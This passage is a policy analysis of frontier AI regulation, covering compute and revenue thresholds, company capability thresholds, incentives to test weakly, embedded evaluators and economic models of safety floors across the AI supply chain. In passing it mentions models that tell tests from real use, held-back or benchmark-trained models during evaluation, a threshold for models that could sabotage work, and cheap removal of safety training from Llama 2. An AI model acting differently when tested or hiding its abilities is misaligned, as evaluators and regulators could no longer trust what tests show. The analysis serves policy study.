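A revenue test directly addresses the burden on small firms and is harder to dodge than a compute line. Suppose the threshold is $500 million, the duties cost $5 million a year, and a company keeps 30 cents of each extra dollar of revenue. It would give up at most $16.7 million of revenue to avoid the duties, so only companies that would otherwise earn between $500 million and about $517 million have a reason to hold back. That range is 3 per cent wide, compared with 33 per cent in the compute example. A company could try to put its AI business into a small subsidiary, but California adds together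 the revenue of a developer and its affiliates.

Anthropic's version adds research spending as an alternative test, so it covers a company that spends billions on training before it earns much. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the result as a set of rules for the top of the industry.

The weakness of exempting small companies is that their models can be as dangerous as a large company's, since the chance of a single disaster doesn't depend on how many customers the developer has. As long as a dangerous model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train, few small firms can build one, so the exemption is fairly safe. It gets riskier as training gets cheaper.

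### Using compute to decide whom to examine

Several researchers would keep the compute threshold but use it only as a first screen. Raman and colleagues describe compute as the common first measure for finding models that need closer evaluation, and Ansari calls it useful for screening but not enough on its own. Kumar and Manning cite Heim and Koessler's similar argument that compute should be an initial filter. Models above the threshold would then be examined, and the heavier duties would depend on the findings.

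This shrinks the jump at the line. If crossing it in the earlier example brought only an examination costing the developer $1 million, the only developers to stop at the line would be those whose best model would take between 1.0 and 1.14 × 10²⁶ FLOP, instead of up to 1.33 × 10²⁶. Because an examination costs less than the full duties, the government could also more easily justify a lower line, which matters if capable models now take less compute. A developer that expects to fail the examination still has a reason to avoid the line, so the saving is largest for developers of harmless models.

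Replacing compute with another measure of training would not remove the problem. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In response, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and called loss an excellent research tool that has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A company that reached the limit could shift its effort to that stage, much as Japanese car makers could make cars heavier to qualify for a looser fuel-economy standard.

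McCandlish concludes that regulators should also consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research. Anthropic's framework allows for this, saying that dangerous models may take less compute to train over time and that a capability threshold may then make sense.

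## Floors that apply above a capability threshold

Leading developers' own safety frameworks mostly rely on capability thresholds. Each threshold describes a dangerous capability, such as giving real help with a biological weapon. A developer whose model has that capability must add safeguards that weaker models don't need. A threshold and its safeguards form a tier, and a framework can have several tiers, each stricter than the one below.

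In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared the policies of twelve companies. Most of the policies set capability thresholds, and eight gave conditions under which the company would halt development.

### From a named danger to a release decision

A developer names a dangerous capability, tests each new model for it and judges whether the model has crossed the threshold. If it has, the developer adds the safeguards required for that tier and delays the release until they are ready.

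*Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two capability thresholds for OpenAI's models. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. Under the *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, OpenAI does not release a High model until safeguards have reduced the risk enough. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. A committee of OpenAI's leaders recommends which safeguards to require.

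Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Google DeepMind (2025) says it runs early-warning tests as a model approaches one, then explicitly decides whether the risk is acceptable. According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, an internal body must approve a safety case, a documented argument that the model is safe enough, before a broad release. The company's newest text, *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1*, dates from April 2026.

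Tests can include written questions, practical tasks and attempts by specialists to get dangerous help from the model. Testers have to try hard to draw out the model's full ability, because a low score may only mean that they failed to do so. Anthropic (2026) records in its public log of policy changes that some of its early tests left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts.

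Even good tests can leave it unclear whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a forthcoming model, though it had not shown that Astra had the capability. It based this judgment on a few days of tests and on experts' assessments.

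OpenAI's framework also did not yet specify what safeguards a Critical finding would require, as the online analysis *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had pointed out. Eleven days later, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework and that its new monitoring used about 20 per cent more computing power.

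### Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has one threshold for known types of weapon and another for novel ones.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon | Chemical or biological, with serious potential for catastrophic damage | Novel, with harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
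| Whom the model could help | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities |
| What the model could do | Help significantly in making or obtaining the weapon and using it | Replace one of the few hundred leading specialists the team would otherwise need |
| Anthropic's own plan | "ASL-3" protections | Protections at least as strong, covering more kinds of use |
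| Latest judgment | Claude Opus 5.5 treated as reaching it | Claude Mythos 5.2 judged not to have crossed it |

The protections under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) include classifiers, smaller models that screen requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Trusted users, such as biologists, can get exemptions. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find ways around the classifiers, and guards the model's parameters against theft. Even so, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) criticizes company thresholds and compute rules for settling little about who may obtain a dangerous capability.

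Anthropic reported its judgment on Opus 5.5 in *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), and judged Mythos 5.2 in November. The two judgments concern different users. A model that teaches a science graduate a lot may add little for a team that already has several PhDs, so crossing the lower threshold doesn't show that a model is close to the higher one. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), agreed with the judgment on Mythos but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance.

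For the higher threshold, Anthropic compares the team's options with those the team would have if the best AI models were still the ones from 2023. If Anthropic instead compared each model with the one before it, a series of small improvements could make novel weapons much easier to develop without any single model crossing the threshold.

If Mythos 5.2 had crossed the capability threshold, Anthropic would have had to extend its protections to more kinds of use and help policymakers prepare for the most likely threats. Anthropic recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry, under which even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to get past the safeguards. This would probably require security of about level four on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard on its own, because its rivals might not do the same.

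Some tiers require even less. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that at the threshold for models that could sabotage work in high-stakes settings, Anthropic commits to describing its models' capabilities and its monitoring. This is closer to a disclosure rule than a safety floor.

### The cost to weaker developers

A uniform floor would require the same safeguards for every model. Suppose three developers sell AI models, and safeguards would cost each of them $40 million a year. The small developer makes a profit of $15 million, the middle one $100 million and the large one $900 million. Without safeguards, the yearly chance that a developer's model causes a catastrophe is 0.01 per cent for the small developer, 0.2 per cent for the middle one and 1 per cent for the large one. Safeguards cut each chance by four-fifths. The capability threshold is set so that the floor applies only to the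 middle and large developers' models.

| Rule | Small | Middle | Large | At least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 0.01% | 0.2% | 1% | 1.21% |
| Uniform floor | closes | 0.04% | 0.2% | 0.24% |
| Tier, correct judgments | 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.2% | 0.25% |
| Tier, large developer wrongly judges its model to be below the line | 0.01% | 0.04% | 1% | 1.05% |

The tier achieves 99 per cent of the uniform floor's reduction in risk, and the small developer stays in business. But almost all of that reduction depends on one judgment by the large developer, which would save $40 million if it judged wrongly.

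Tiers also give developers a reason to stay below the threshold. Japanese car makers qualified for looser fuel-economy targets by making their cars heavier, which worked against the rule's purpose. An AI developer can stay below a threshold for biological weapons capability by leaving certain research papers out of its training data, and if that makes the model worse at weapons work, the rule has achieved its purpose. The danger is that a developer can also lower the model's test result without changing what the model can do.

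### Why a developer might test less

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its new model has crossed a threshold. Safeguards would cost $40 million. A thorough test costs $2 million and detects 90 per cent of models that have crossed the threshold, while a quick test costs $200,000 and detects 40 per cent. Neither test flags models below the threshold.

| Choice | Cost of test | Expected cost of safeguards | Total | Chance of releasing a dangerous model without safeguards |
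|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | $0 | $0 | $0 | 30% |
| Quick test | $0.2m | $4.8m | $5.0m | 18% |
| Thorough test | $2m | $10.8m | $12.8m | 3% |

Choosing the thorough test costs the developer $7.8 million more than choosing the quick one, and $6 million of that is for safeguards it would otherwise avoid. The developer prefers the thorough test only if releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would cost it more than $52 million, but California's largest fine is $1 million per violation.

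A catastrophe would cost the developer far more, but one might never happen. If one such release in a hundred led to a disaster that investigators traced to the developer, the loss would have to exceed $5.2 billion to give the developer a financial reason to test well. The most valuable AI companies could lose that much, so they have some reason to test well without a rule. A company worth $500 million does not, because it cannot lose more than it is worth.

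The result also depends on what the rule requires when nobody knows whether a model is above the threshold. If a developer must add safeguards unless a test clears the model, a developer that skips the test pays the full $40 million, so it will test. OpenAI used this kind of standard when it acted because it could not rule out a dangerous capability. But the quick test is still the cheapest choice, so someone other than the developer has to decide which tests are good enough.

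Companies have not always chosen the narrow reading. OpenAI publicly disclosed its doubts about Astra. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, as it had promised for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

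Company policies still leave companies a lot of discretion. Of the twelve policies in METR's comparison, only seven covered how to draw out a model's full abilities, and nine covered how often to test.

### Test results and real danger

A model that can answer written questions about laboratory work can still be little help to someone doing it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

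This is a reason to doubt any threshold based on written tests alone. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), xAI bases its thresholds on public benchmarks for dangerous capabilities. Outsiders can check the scores, and a company cannot easily reinterpret them. But the scores don't measure how much more likely a real attack has become, which a trial like Hong's helps to estimate.

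But the trial does not show that the thresholds are too strict. It could reliably detect only large effects. If 5 per cent of novices would finish the tasks without AI and 10 per cent with it, a trial with 76 or 77 people in each group would miss the difference about four times in five. The models it tested are more than a year old, and newer ones are much more capable. The trial also provides no evidence about Anthropic's higher threshold, which concerns well-funded teams of trained scientists.

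A model's abilities also depend on its surroundings. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines advanced AI by capability, and its boundary moves with a model's tools, permissions and operating environment. A model that is harmless in a chat window may cross a threshold once a customer connects it to laboratory software, so a pre-release test can go out of date even if the model doesn't change. Models also increasingly show signs of distinguishing tests from real use, so a safe test result may not hold after release.

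One response is to set the trigger well below the point of danger. Raman and colleagues recommend such margins, and favor "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of caution. In practice the size of the margin is hard to choose. Anthropic's original policy called for a sixfold buffer in the scale of training between the level its tests detect and the dangerous level. In 2024 the company found that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer, and that its methods could not predict it with confidence. This supports Mowshowitz's doubt about catching a sudden jump in capability.

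### Thresholds that a company can rewrite

Anthropic has issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. In May 2026 it reworded the higher threshold for weapons, which had concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". A model now meets the threshold only if it could replace world-leading specialists in developing a novel weapon from start to finish, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Anthropic calls the change a clarification.

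The new threshold looks harder to cross, because a model could help such a team a great deal without replacing its best specialist. Anthropic judged Mythos 5.2 under the new wording six months later, so that judgment does not show whether the model would have crossed the old threshold. However, the old wording left "moderately resourced" open to argument, and a company would find it harder to reinterpret a precise definition in a difficult case.

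Rewriting a threshold can also correct mistakes. In April 2026 Anthropic changed an ambiguous threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Readers could have thought it meant doubling each researcher's productivity, but Anthropic meant doubling the pace of progress in AI capabilities, which is much harder. If AI models normally gain as much in a year as they would from a ninefold increase in training scale, doubling the pace would mean a yearly gain equivalent to an 81-fold increase. Applying the revised threshold still requires judgment, because Anthropic must also decide whether automation plausibly caused much of the change in pace.

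A framework can also leave a danger out. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI's framework covers only specific, named, measurable dangers. For instance, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and now handles it through other policies. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which uses the EU's term "systemic risk", includes a tier for harmful manipulation. Laws can therefore lead a company to cover dangers that its own framework omits.

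Google DeepMind has published four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework since May 2024. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the latest version, finds it better than the previous one but still dependent on internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders. California requires large developers to publish and justify any material change to their frameworks, but they can change a threshold without the state's approval.

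### Hazard levels set by the government

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, would take the choice of thresholds away from companies. Federal agencies responsible for standards, energy, defence, intelligence and health would jointly define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The scheme is based on the Energy Department's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would test them against real incidents.

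A shared scale would stop a company from lowering its own standard and let outsiders compare developers. In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups likewise asked for binding standards set by the government, not AI companies. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) calls for clear triggers for action before a crisis.

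Measuring AI is harder than weighing nuclear material, though. The proposal gives agencies six months to publish the levels and a plan for putting them into effect. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises another proposed federal framework for relying on tests that do not yet exist, and expects them to take years to build. The agencies could meet a six-month deadline by writing broad levels and leaving the detailed tests for later. Companies would then still decide much of what counts as crossing a threshold, unless the government had its own testers.

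The proposal would place federal examiners inside the leading companies, with full access to their models and facilities, to check that safeguards match each model's hazard level. But the only penalties it describes are in its section on AI for high-risk military and intelligence work. It does not set out what would happen if an examiner and a company disagreed over the hazard level of a commercial model.

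Britain has a similar gap. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists gaps in the country's regulation, including the lack of legal powers to access models, a definition of acceptable risk, independent verification and the power to stop a developer.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Two American companies have already given outside evaluators internal access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff had employee-like access, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station in banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes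 independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

Evaluators with this kind of access could make the quick test in the earlier example less attractive. Unlike outsiders who receive only the finished model, they may see whether the developer ran weak tests or ignored a worrying result. If the developer expects them to report a poor test, and customers or regulators respond, the quick test may no longer save it money.

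Unlike bank examiners, these evaluators cannot order a company to do anything, and they need its consent for access. Evaluators who want to keep that access may hesitate to embarrass the company. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports questions about both their independence and the state of the science. Because METR works at both companies, a flaw in its methods could affect two of the leading developers at once.

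A law could set the terms of access. In its June 2026 proposal, Anthropic asked governments to require developers to engage external evaluators. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* goes further and suggests that third parties should ultimately decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate. The company that pays for the safeguards would then no longer make that judgment.

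### Triggers tied to a general capability index

Another proposal is to measure a model's overall ability rather than specific dangers. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the government could use an index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Developers would have to devote a minimum share of their computing power to serving outside customers, perhaps 70 per cent, and another share, perhaps 25 per cent, to safety research that they publish. The government would raise or lower these shares according to measured capabilities.

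Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index in November, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, November 2026), and the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. At that pace, a trigger at 181 would take effect in about six months. A two-point measurement error would shift the date by about seven weeks.

An index is easy to apply, and a developer cannot stay under it just by finding more efficient training methods. But it is a poor guide to any one danger. A developer that removed everything about viruses from its training data might lose almost no points, and would still have the same duties as one that kept it all. A small model built only for designing viruses could score near zero. Developers might also train their models on the benchmarks, or hold back their best version during the test. Lifland and colleagues recommend including some private benchmarks, which would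 be harder to train on.

For the long run, they prefer a limit on risk itself, which outside assessors would estimate. Their example, a limit of 1 per cent existential risk a month, would still allow about 11 per cent over a year. They acknowledge that such estimates are subjective and that a careless or hostile government could misuse them.

### Using compute and capability together

A capability threshold works only if somebody tests the models well. An independent body can test just the models above a compute cutoff, and only those it finds dangerous need the safeguards. When few models are dangerous, this costs much less than applying strict duties to every model above the cutoff.

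Kumar and Manning's median forecasts imply about 32 new models above 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Suppose examining a model costs $1 million, safeguarding it costs $40 million, and four of the 32 models can give dangerous help. Requiring safeguards for all 32 costs $1.28 billion. Examining all 32 and safeguarding only the four dangerous ones costs $192 million. The saving shrinks by $40 million with each additional dangerous model and disappears only if all 32 are dangerous. If nearly all of them are, a uniform floor above the compute threshold costs little more than examining each model first, and it is simpler and harder to evade.

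The combination also works better if a model above the compute line counts as dangerous until an examination clears it. Developers then have a reason to cooperate quickly, because full safeguards apply until the model is cleared. For models below the line, a general index is more useful as a second filter than as a trigger for duties. An examiner could run its benchmarks on any model on sale and look more closely at those that score as well as models above the compute line. Specialised biology models would still need their own filter, because they can be dangerous despite little training compute and a low general score.

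## Floors on model developers and on firms that adapt their models

Safety laws and company thresholds mostly apply to the company that trains a model, but many people use that model only through another company's product. For example, Harvey sells lawyers an AI assistant that it makes by fine-tuning OpenAI's models, or training them further, on its own legal data (Qian, Mehra and Liu, *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, 2026). A government can set a floor for the developer, for the firm that adapts the model, or for both.

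Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show that a weak floor on the specialist alone can make the finished product less safe, even though the specialist knows how people will use it. The developer cuts back on safety because the floor binds its customer, whereas the leading firm in Garella's model cut its quality when a floor improved its rival.

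### How the two firms share the work

The developer moves first and brings the model's safety from zero up to β₀, at a cost of c₀β₀². The specialist then raises it to β₁, at a cost of c₁(β₁ − β₀)². The finished product earns *r*β₁, so buyers pay more for a safer one. The developer gets a share δ of that revenue and the specialist gets the rest:

- Developer's profit: δ*r*β₁ − c₀β₀²
- Specialist's profit: (1 − δ)*r*β₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

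If either firm refuses to take part, both earn nothing. The government announces any floors before the firms invest.

Suppose c₀, c₁ and *r* are all 1 and the firms split revenue equally. Each extra point of safety earns the specialist 0.5, and its marginal cost is twice the amount it has already added, so it adds 0.25 however much the developer has added. The developer knows this, so it expects every point it adds to reach the finished product, and it also adds 0.25. Final safety is 0.50. Each firm receives 0.25, spends 0.0625 and makes a profit of 0.1875.

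Now suppose the government requires the specialist's product to reach 0.40. This lowers the product's safety, even though it already exceeds 0.40. If the developer invests nothing, the specialist would stop at 0.25 without a floor but must reach 0.40 with one. Reaching 0.40 costs the specialist 0.16 and earns it 0.20, so it makes 0.04 and stays in business. The developer then receives 0.20 without spending anything, more than the 0.1875 it earns by investing. It therefore stops investing, and final safety falls to 0.40.

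| Floor | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.40 on the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 1.0 on the specialist | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 on the developer | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| 0.5 on the developer, 1.0 on the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

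With a floor of θ on the specialist, the developer earns θ/2 by doing nothing, which is more than 0.1875 when θ is above 0.375. Floors between 0.375 and 0.50 therefore reduce safety. Lower floors change nothing, and higher ones cannot reduce safety because they require the product to be safer than it was before.

A strict floor on the specialist alone raises safety, but at the specialist's expense. When the floor is 1.0, the developer contributes just enough to stop the specialist from leaving and keeps all the profit. A floor on the developer alone never backfires in this example. Each increase in that floor raises final safety by the same amount, because the specialist still adds its 0.25, until the developer gives up at a floor of about 0.68.

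### When a weak floor backfires

Laufer and colleagues prove that the effect does not depend on these particular numbers. Some floor on the specialist, set below the safety level the firms would choose anyway, lowers safety whenever costs are quadratic, as above, safety earns some revenue, and each firm gets a fixed share of that revenue, more than zero but less than all of it. They expect the proof to carry over to costs that rise more steeply.

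This happens because a small drop in safety costs the developer very little revenue but saves it a substantial part of its spending. In the example, the developer saves 0.0625 by investing nothing and loses half a point of revenue for each point that safety falls, so it is willing to let safety fall by up to 0.125, from 0.50 to 0.375.

The range of harmful floors is wider when the developer gets more of the revenue, because it was already doing more of the safety work. Only floors between 0.45 and 0.50 backfire if the developer takes 20 per cent, but they start to backfire at about 0.30 if it takes 80 per cent.

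Renegotiation can narrow the range of floors that backfire. In the full version of the model, the firms agree on their shares after the government announces the floor. If they choose the split that maximizes their total profit, the developer gets just under 40 per cent of the revenue at a floor of 0.40. With that share the developer gains nothing by slacking, and safety stays at 0.50. Only floors above about 0.44 still backfire. In Laufer and colleagues' own example, with a floor of 0.49, the developer takes 88 per cent of the revenue, safety falls only to 0.49, and the specialist makes no profit.

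The effect can be larger when the floor covers only some of the developer's customers. Suppose the developer supplies a maker of medical software and a maker of games on the same equal terms. With no floor, it invests 0.50 because its work earns revenue from two products, and both products reach 0.75. If the government sets a floor of 0.70 for medical software only, the developer no longer needs to invest for that product's sake, so it invests 0.25, as if the games company were its only customer. The medical product falls to 0.70 and the game to 0.50.

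A stricter floor of 0.90 improves the medical product, but the game stays at 0.50, so average safety falls from 0.75 to 0.70. A regulator that inspected only medical software would count the stricter floor as a success.

Laufer and colleagues also let the firms invest in performance as well as safety. They solved 49,686 versions of this game and again found that floors just below the voluntary level backfire if they fall mainly on the specialist. When they regulated only the specialist, the developer usually put all its effort into performance and left safety to the specialist. In another example with three specialists, a floor on the specialists alone lowered safety in two of the three products, and adding a floor on the developer removed the problem.

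### Floors as a commitment

With floors of 0.5 on the developer and 1.0 on the specialist, safety doubles and both firms' profits rise by a third. The rise in profits is surprising because a floor only takes options away from the firms.

Each firm pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only half the revenue from it, so both do too little. Their total profit is highest when each adds 0.50. They could agree to do this, but the specialist moves last. Once the developer has added 0.50, the specialist earns 0.25 by keeping the agreement and 0.3125 by adding only 0.25. The developer would then be left with 0.125, less than it earns without an agreement. It expects this, so it doesn't invest the extra amount. A floor on the specialist makes the agreement credible, and a floor on the developer stops it from investing too little itself.

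For any split that gives both firms something, Laufer and colleagues prove that raising the developer's floor slightly above its voluntary level, and the specialist's by twice as much, makes both firms better off. They suggest this may be why some AI companies ask for regulation. This explanation is more charitable than Lutz's, in which a firm wants a floor because it will drive out a rival.

A contract might achieve the same result as a government floor, though. If a regulator can measure safety well enough to enforce a floor, the two firms could write the same level into their agreement, and either could sue if the other missed it. The argument for a government floor is therefore strongest where a regulator can see something a customer cannot, such as a developer's internal tests.

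The firms also stop gaining if the floors are set too high. In the example, both do better than with no rule as long as each adds less than 0.75, so floors above 0.75 and 1.5 would cost them money.

### What the model leaves out

There is only one developer in this example. If a rival offered a model that already had a safety level of 0.25, a specialist left with a profit of 0.04 would switch to it, and the fear of losing customers could keep the first developer investing.

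The model also leaves out harm to outsiders. In it, safety is profitable because buyers want it, as they would want a legal assistant that does not invent cases. Few buyers pay extra for an AI model that won't help a stranger build a weapon. If that kind of safety earns nothing, firms provide none voluntarily, so there is none for a weak floor to reduce. The backfiring result therefore matters more for everyday reliability than for catastrophic misuse.

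Harm to outsiders also changes which floors are best. If each point of safety in the example were worth as much to outsiders as to buyers, the best floors would be 1.0 and 2.0, at which both firms just break even.

Laufer and colleagues assume that safety is a single number everyone can measure and that penalties are strict enough that nobody breaks the rule. In practice, a specialist may be unable to repair a model whose inner workings it cannot see. A developer that expects this has a reason to keep investing in safety, because neither firm earns anything from a product that fails inspection. The paper is theoretical and contains no evidence that any developer has cut its safety work because its customers were regulated.

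In the one-attribute model, the specialist can only add safety. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) point out in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that firms adapting a model can also make it more dangerous, sometimes unintentionally, by improving its capabilities or weakening its safeguards. They cite research in which people cheaply removed the safety training from a version of Llama 2, an open-weight model made by Meta. Where that is possible, a floor on the developer does not guarantee the safety of the finished product.

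### Why business customers pay for safer models

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents a second model, which does not produce the backfiring effect. One developer supplies several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot to serve customers. The chatbot lowers their costs but sometimes gives a customer wrong advice about cancelling a booking, which damages the agency's reputation or brings a fine. Safety training makes such accidents rarer.

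If the developer trains on *n* units of safety data and a firm adds *k* units of its own, the firm's product reaches a safety level of *k* + *n*^ρ. The exponent ρ is below 1 because general data helps less with a particular firm's tasks. Accidents add *b* divided by the safety level to the power β to the cost of each sale. If a unit of data costs the firm λ, and *A* measures how much its profit falls when its cost per sale rises, the firm wants a safety level of

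(β*bA*/λ)^(1/(1 + β))

and adds just enough data to get there. Firms therefore want safer models when accidents are expensive, when they sell a lot, and when safety data is cheap.

Competition gives each firm a further motive to improve safety, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals. The firms as a group do not benefit from sales that move between them. With ten firms selling fairly similar products (γ = 0.5 in Tsoy's notation), a cut in cost per sale is worth four times as much to one firm as to the group. If β is 1, each firm then aims for twice the safety level that would maximise their joint profit. But more rivals also reduce each firm's profit, and Tsoy finds that adding firms lowers the safety level each one wants.

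The developer earns money from safety indirectly, through the fee it negotiates with each firm. A safer model saves the firm money, so the firm will pay more, but the developer gets only part of the saving. Suppose there are ten firms, the developer gets half of each one's gain through a flat subscription, ρ is 0.5, and data costs everyone the same. The developer uses 6.25 units of data, although 25 would be best for the industry. If it charged by usage instead, it would use only about 4.1 units, because a usage fee also makes each of its customers' sales more expensive.

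If every firm wants a safety level of 8, this underinvestment wastes money but does not make products less safe. Each firm adds 5.5 units to reach 8, instead of the 3 it would have needed if the developer had used 25. The industry spends about 10 per cent more than necessary.

### Which interventions raise safety in that market

The table applies Tsoy's formulas to the same ten firms, with β equal to 1.

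| Intervention | Developer's data | Each firm's data | Final safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.25 | 5.5 | 8 |
| Finished products must reach 6 | 6.25 | 5.5 | 8 |
| Finished products must reach 10 | 6.25 | 7.5 | 10 |
| Developer must use 25 | 25 | 3 | 8 |
| Developer must use 100 | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| Accidents cost firms twice as much | 6.25 | 8.8 | 11.3 |
| Subsidy halves firms' data costs | 1.6 | 10.1 | 11.3 |

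In this example, a floor on finished products raises safety only if it is strict. A moderate floor on the developer saves the industry money but leaves final safety unchanged, because the firms do less safety work themselves. Larger fines for accidents raise safety but reduce profits, and might make some firms slower to adopt AI. A subsidy to firms avoids that problem but costs the government money, and in this example the developer does less safety work because its customers can now do it cheaply.

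If the government moves part of the firms' existing liability to the developer, nobody invests more or less, because the developer raises its fees to match. Adding liability beyond what firms already face usually raises safety if most accidents are avoidable. If many are unavoidable, it mainly makes the business less profitable, and safety can fall.

Qian and colleagues study other policies for a developer that sells to two competing firms. They look at consumer benefit rather than safety, but quality depends on each firm's spending on fine-tuning. Policies that push prices down can reduce that spending, so they help consumers only when computing or data preparation is expensive. Subsidies for computing help only when those costs are low. Policies that make firms compete on quality always help consumers but reduce the firms' profits. One example is the US Federal Trade Commission's action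 against DoNotPay, which had advertised its product as a robot lawyer. A rule against false claims can encourage quality without setting a floor.

### Why the two models disagree

Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs and their omission of competition and the details of bargaining. The timing of the payment agreement seems especially important. In the first model, the developer's share of revenue is fixed before it invests, so it loses nothing when the specialist has to spend more. In the second, the developer bargains over its fee after investing. If it has invested little, its customers must spend more themselves and will pay less for its AI model.

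Real contracts lie somewhere between the two. According to Qian and colleagues, developers usually charge customers by how much data they use for fine-tuning and how much text they later process. A bank negotiating a large contract can demand a discount for the extra safety work it had to do, but a small customer paying a listed price cannot, so Laufer and colleagues' assumption probably suits the small customer better.

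The models also differ on what a specialist does when its supplier improves. Laufer and colleagues assume that the specialist always adds the same amount, so a stricter floor on the developer has its full effect. Tsoy assumes that firms aim for a fixed level, so they do less when the developer does more. The first assumption seems more plausible when the specialist works on problems the developer never touched, such as errors in legal citations, and the second when both train the model to refuse the same requests.

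Neither model fits catastrophic risks well. Tsoy explicitly excludes them, and also assumes that all the firms are alike and that enforcement is perfect.

### Who has duties under current law

The EU's AI Act distinguishes general-purpose models from the products built on them. A developer must tell firms that build on its model what the model can and cannot do and how to integrate it, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

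A firm that adapts somebody else's model usually has none of a developer's duties. That changes if the firm significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, as CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains. A rough sign of such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. If the firm cannot find out how much that was, the threshold is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. A firm that does take on a developer's duties normally has to document only its own changes, but it takes on the full duties if the modified model poses systemic risk.

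The compute test is a poor guide to how dangerous a modification is. If a model took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, a firm could use 10²⁵ FLOP to modify it, or about $10 million of compute at the prices assumed earlier, without crossing the threshold. Removing a model's safeguards can take far less compute. The Commission could still find such a change significant, since the threshold is only indicative.

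Firms that build products for sensitive uses, such as hiring or medical devices, will have separate duties for systems the Act calls high-risk. Because these duties include reaching an appropriate level of accuracy, they come closer to a floor on the finished product. In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties in an amending regulation that Cooley summarises. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the delay was partly because the technical standards were not ready, and the new dates are 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into other products.

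*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) imposes duties only on companies that have themselves used, or intend to use, enough compute to pass the state's threshold. Almost no firm that merely adapts a model would use that much. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the law also does not make developers liable for what happens downstream.

### What the models predict for that division

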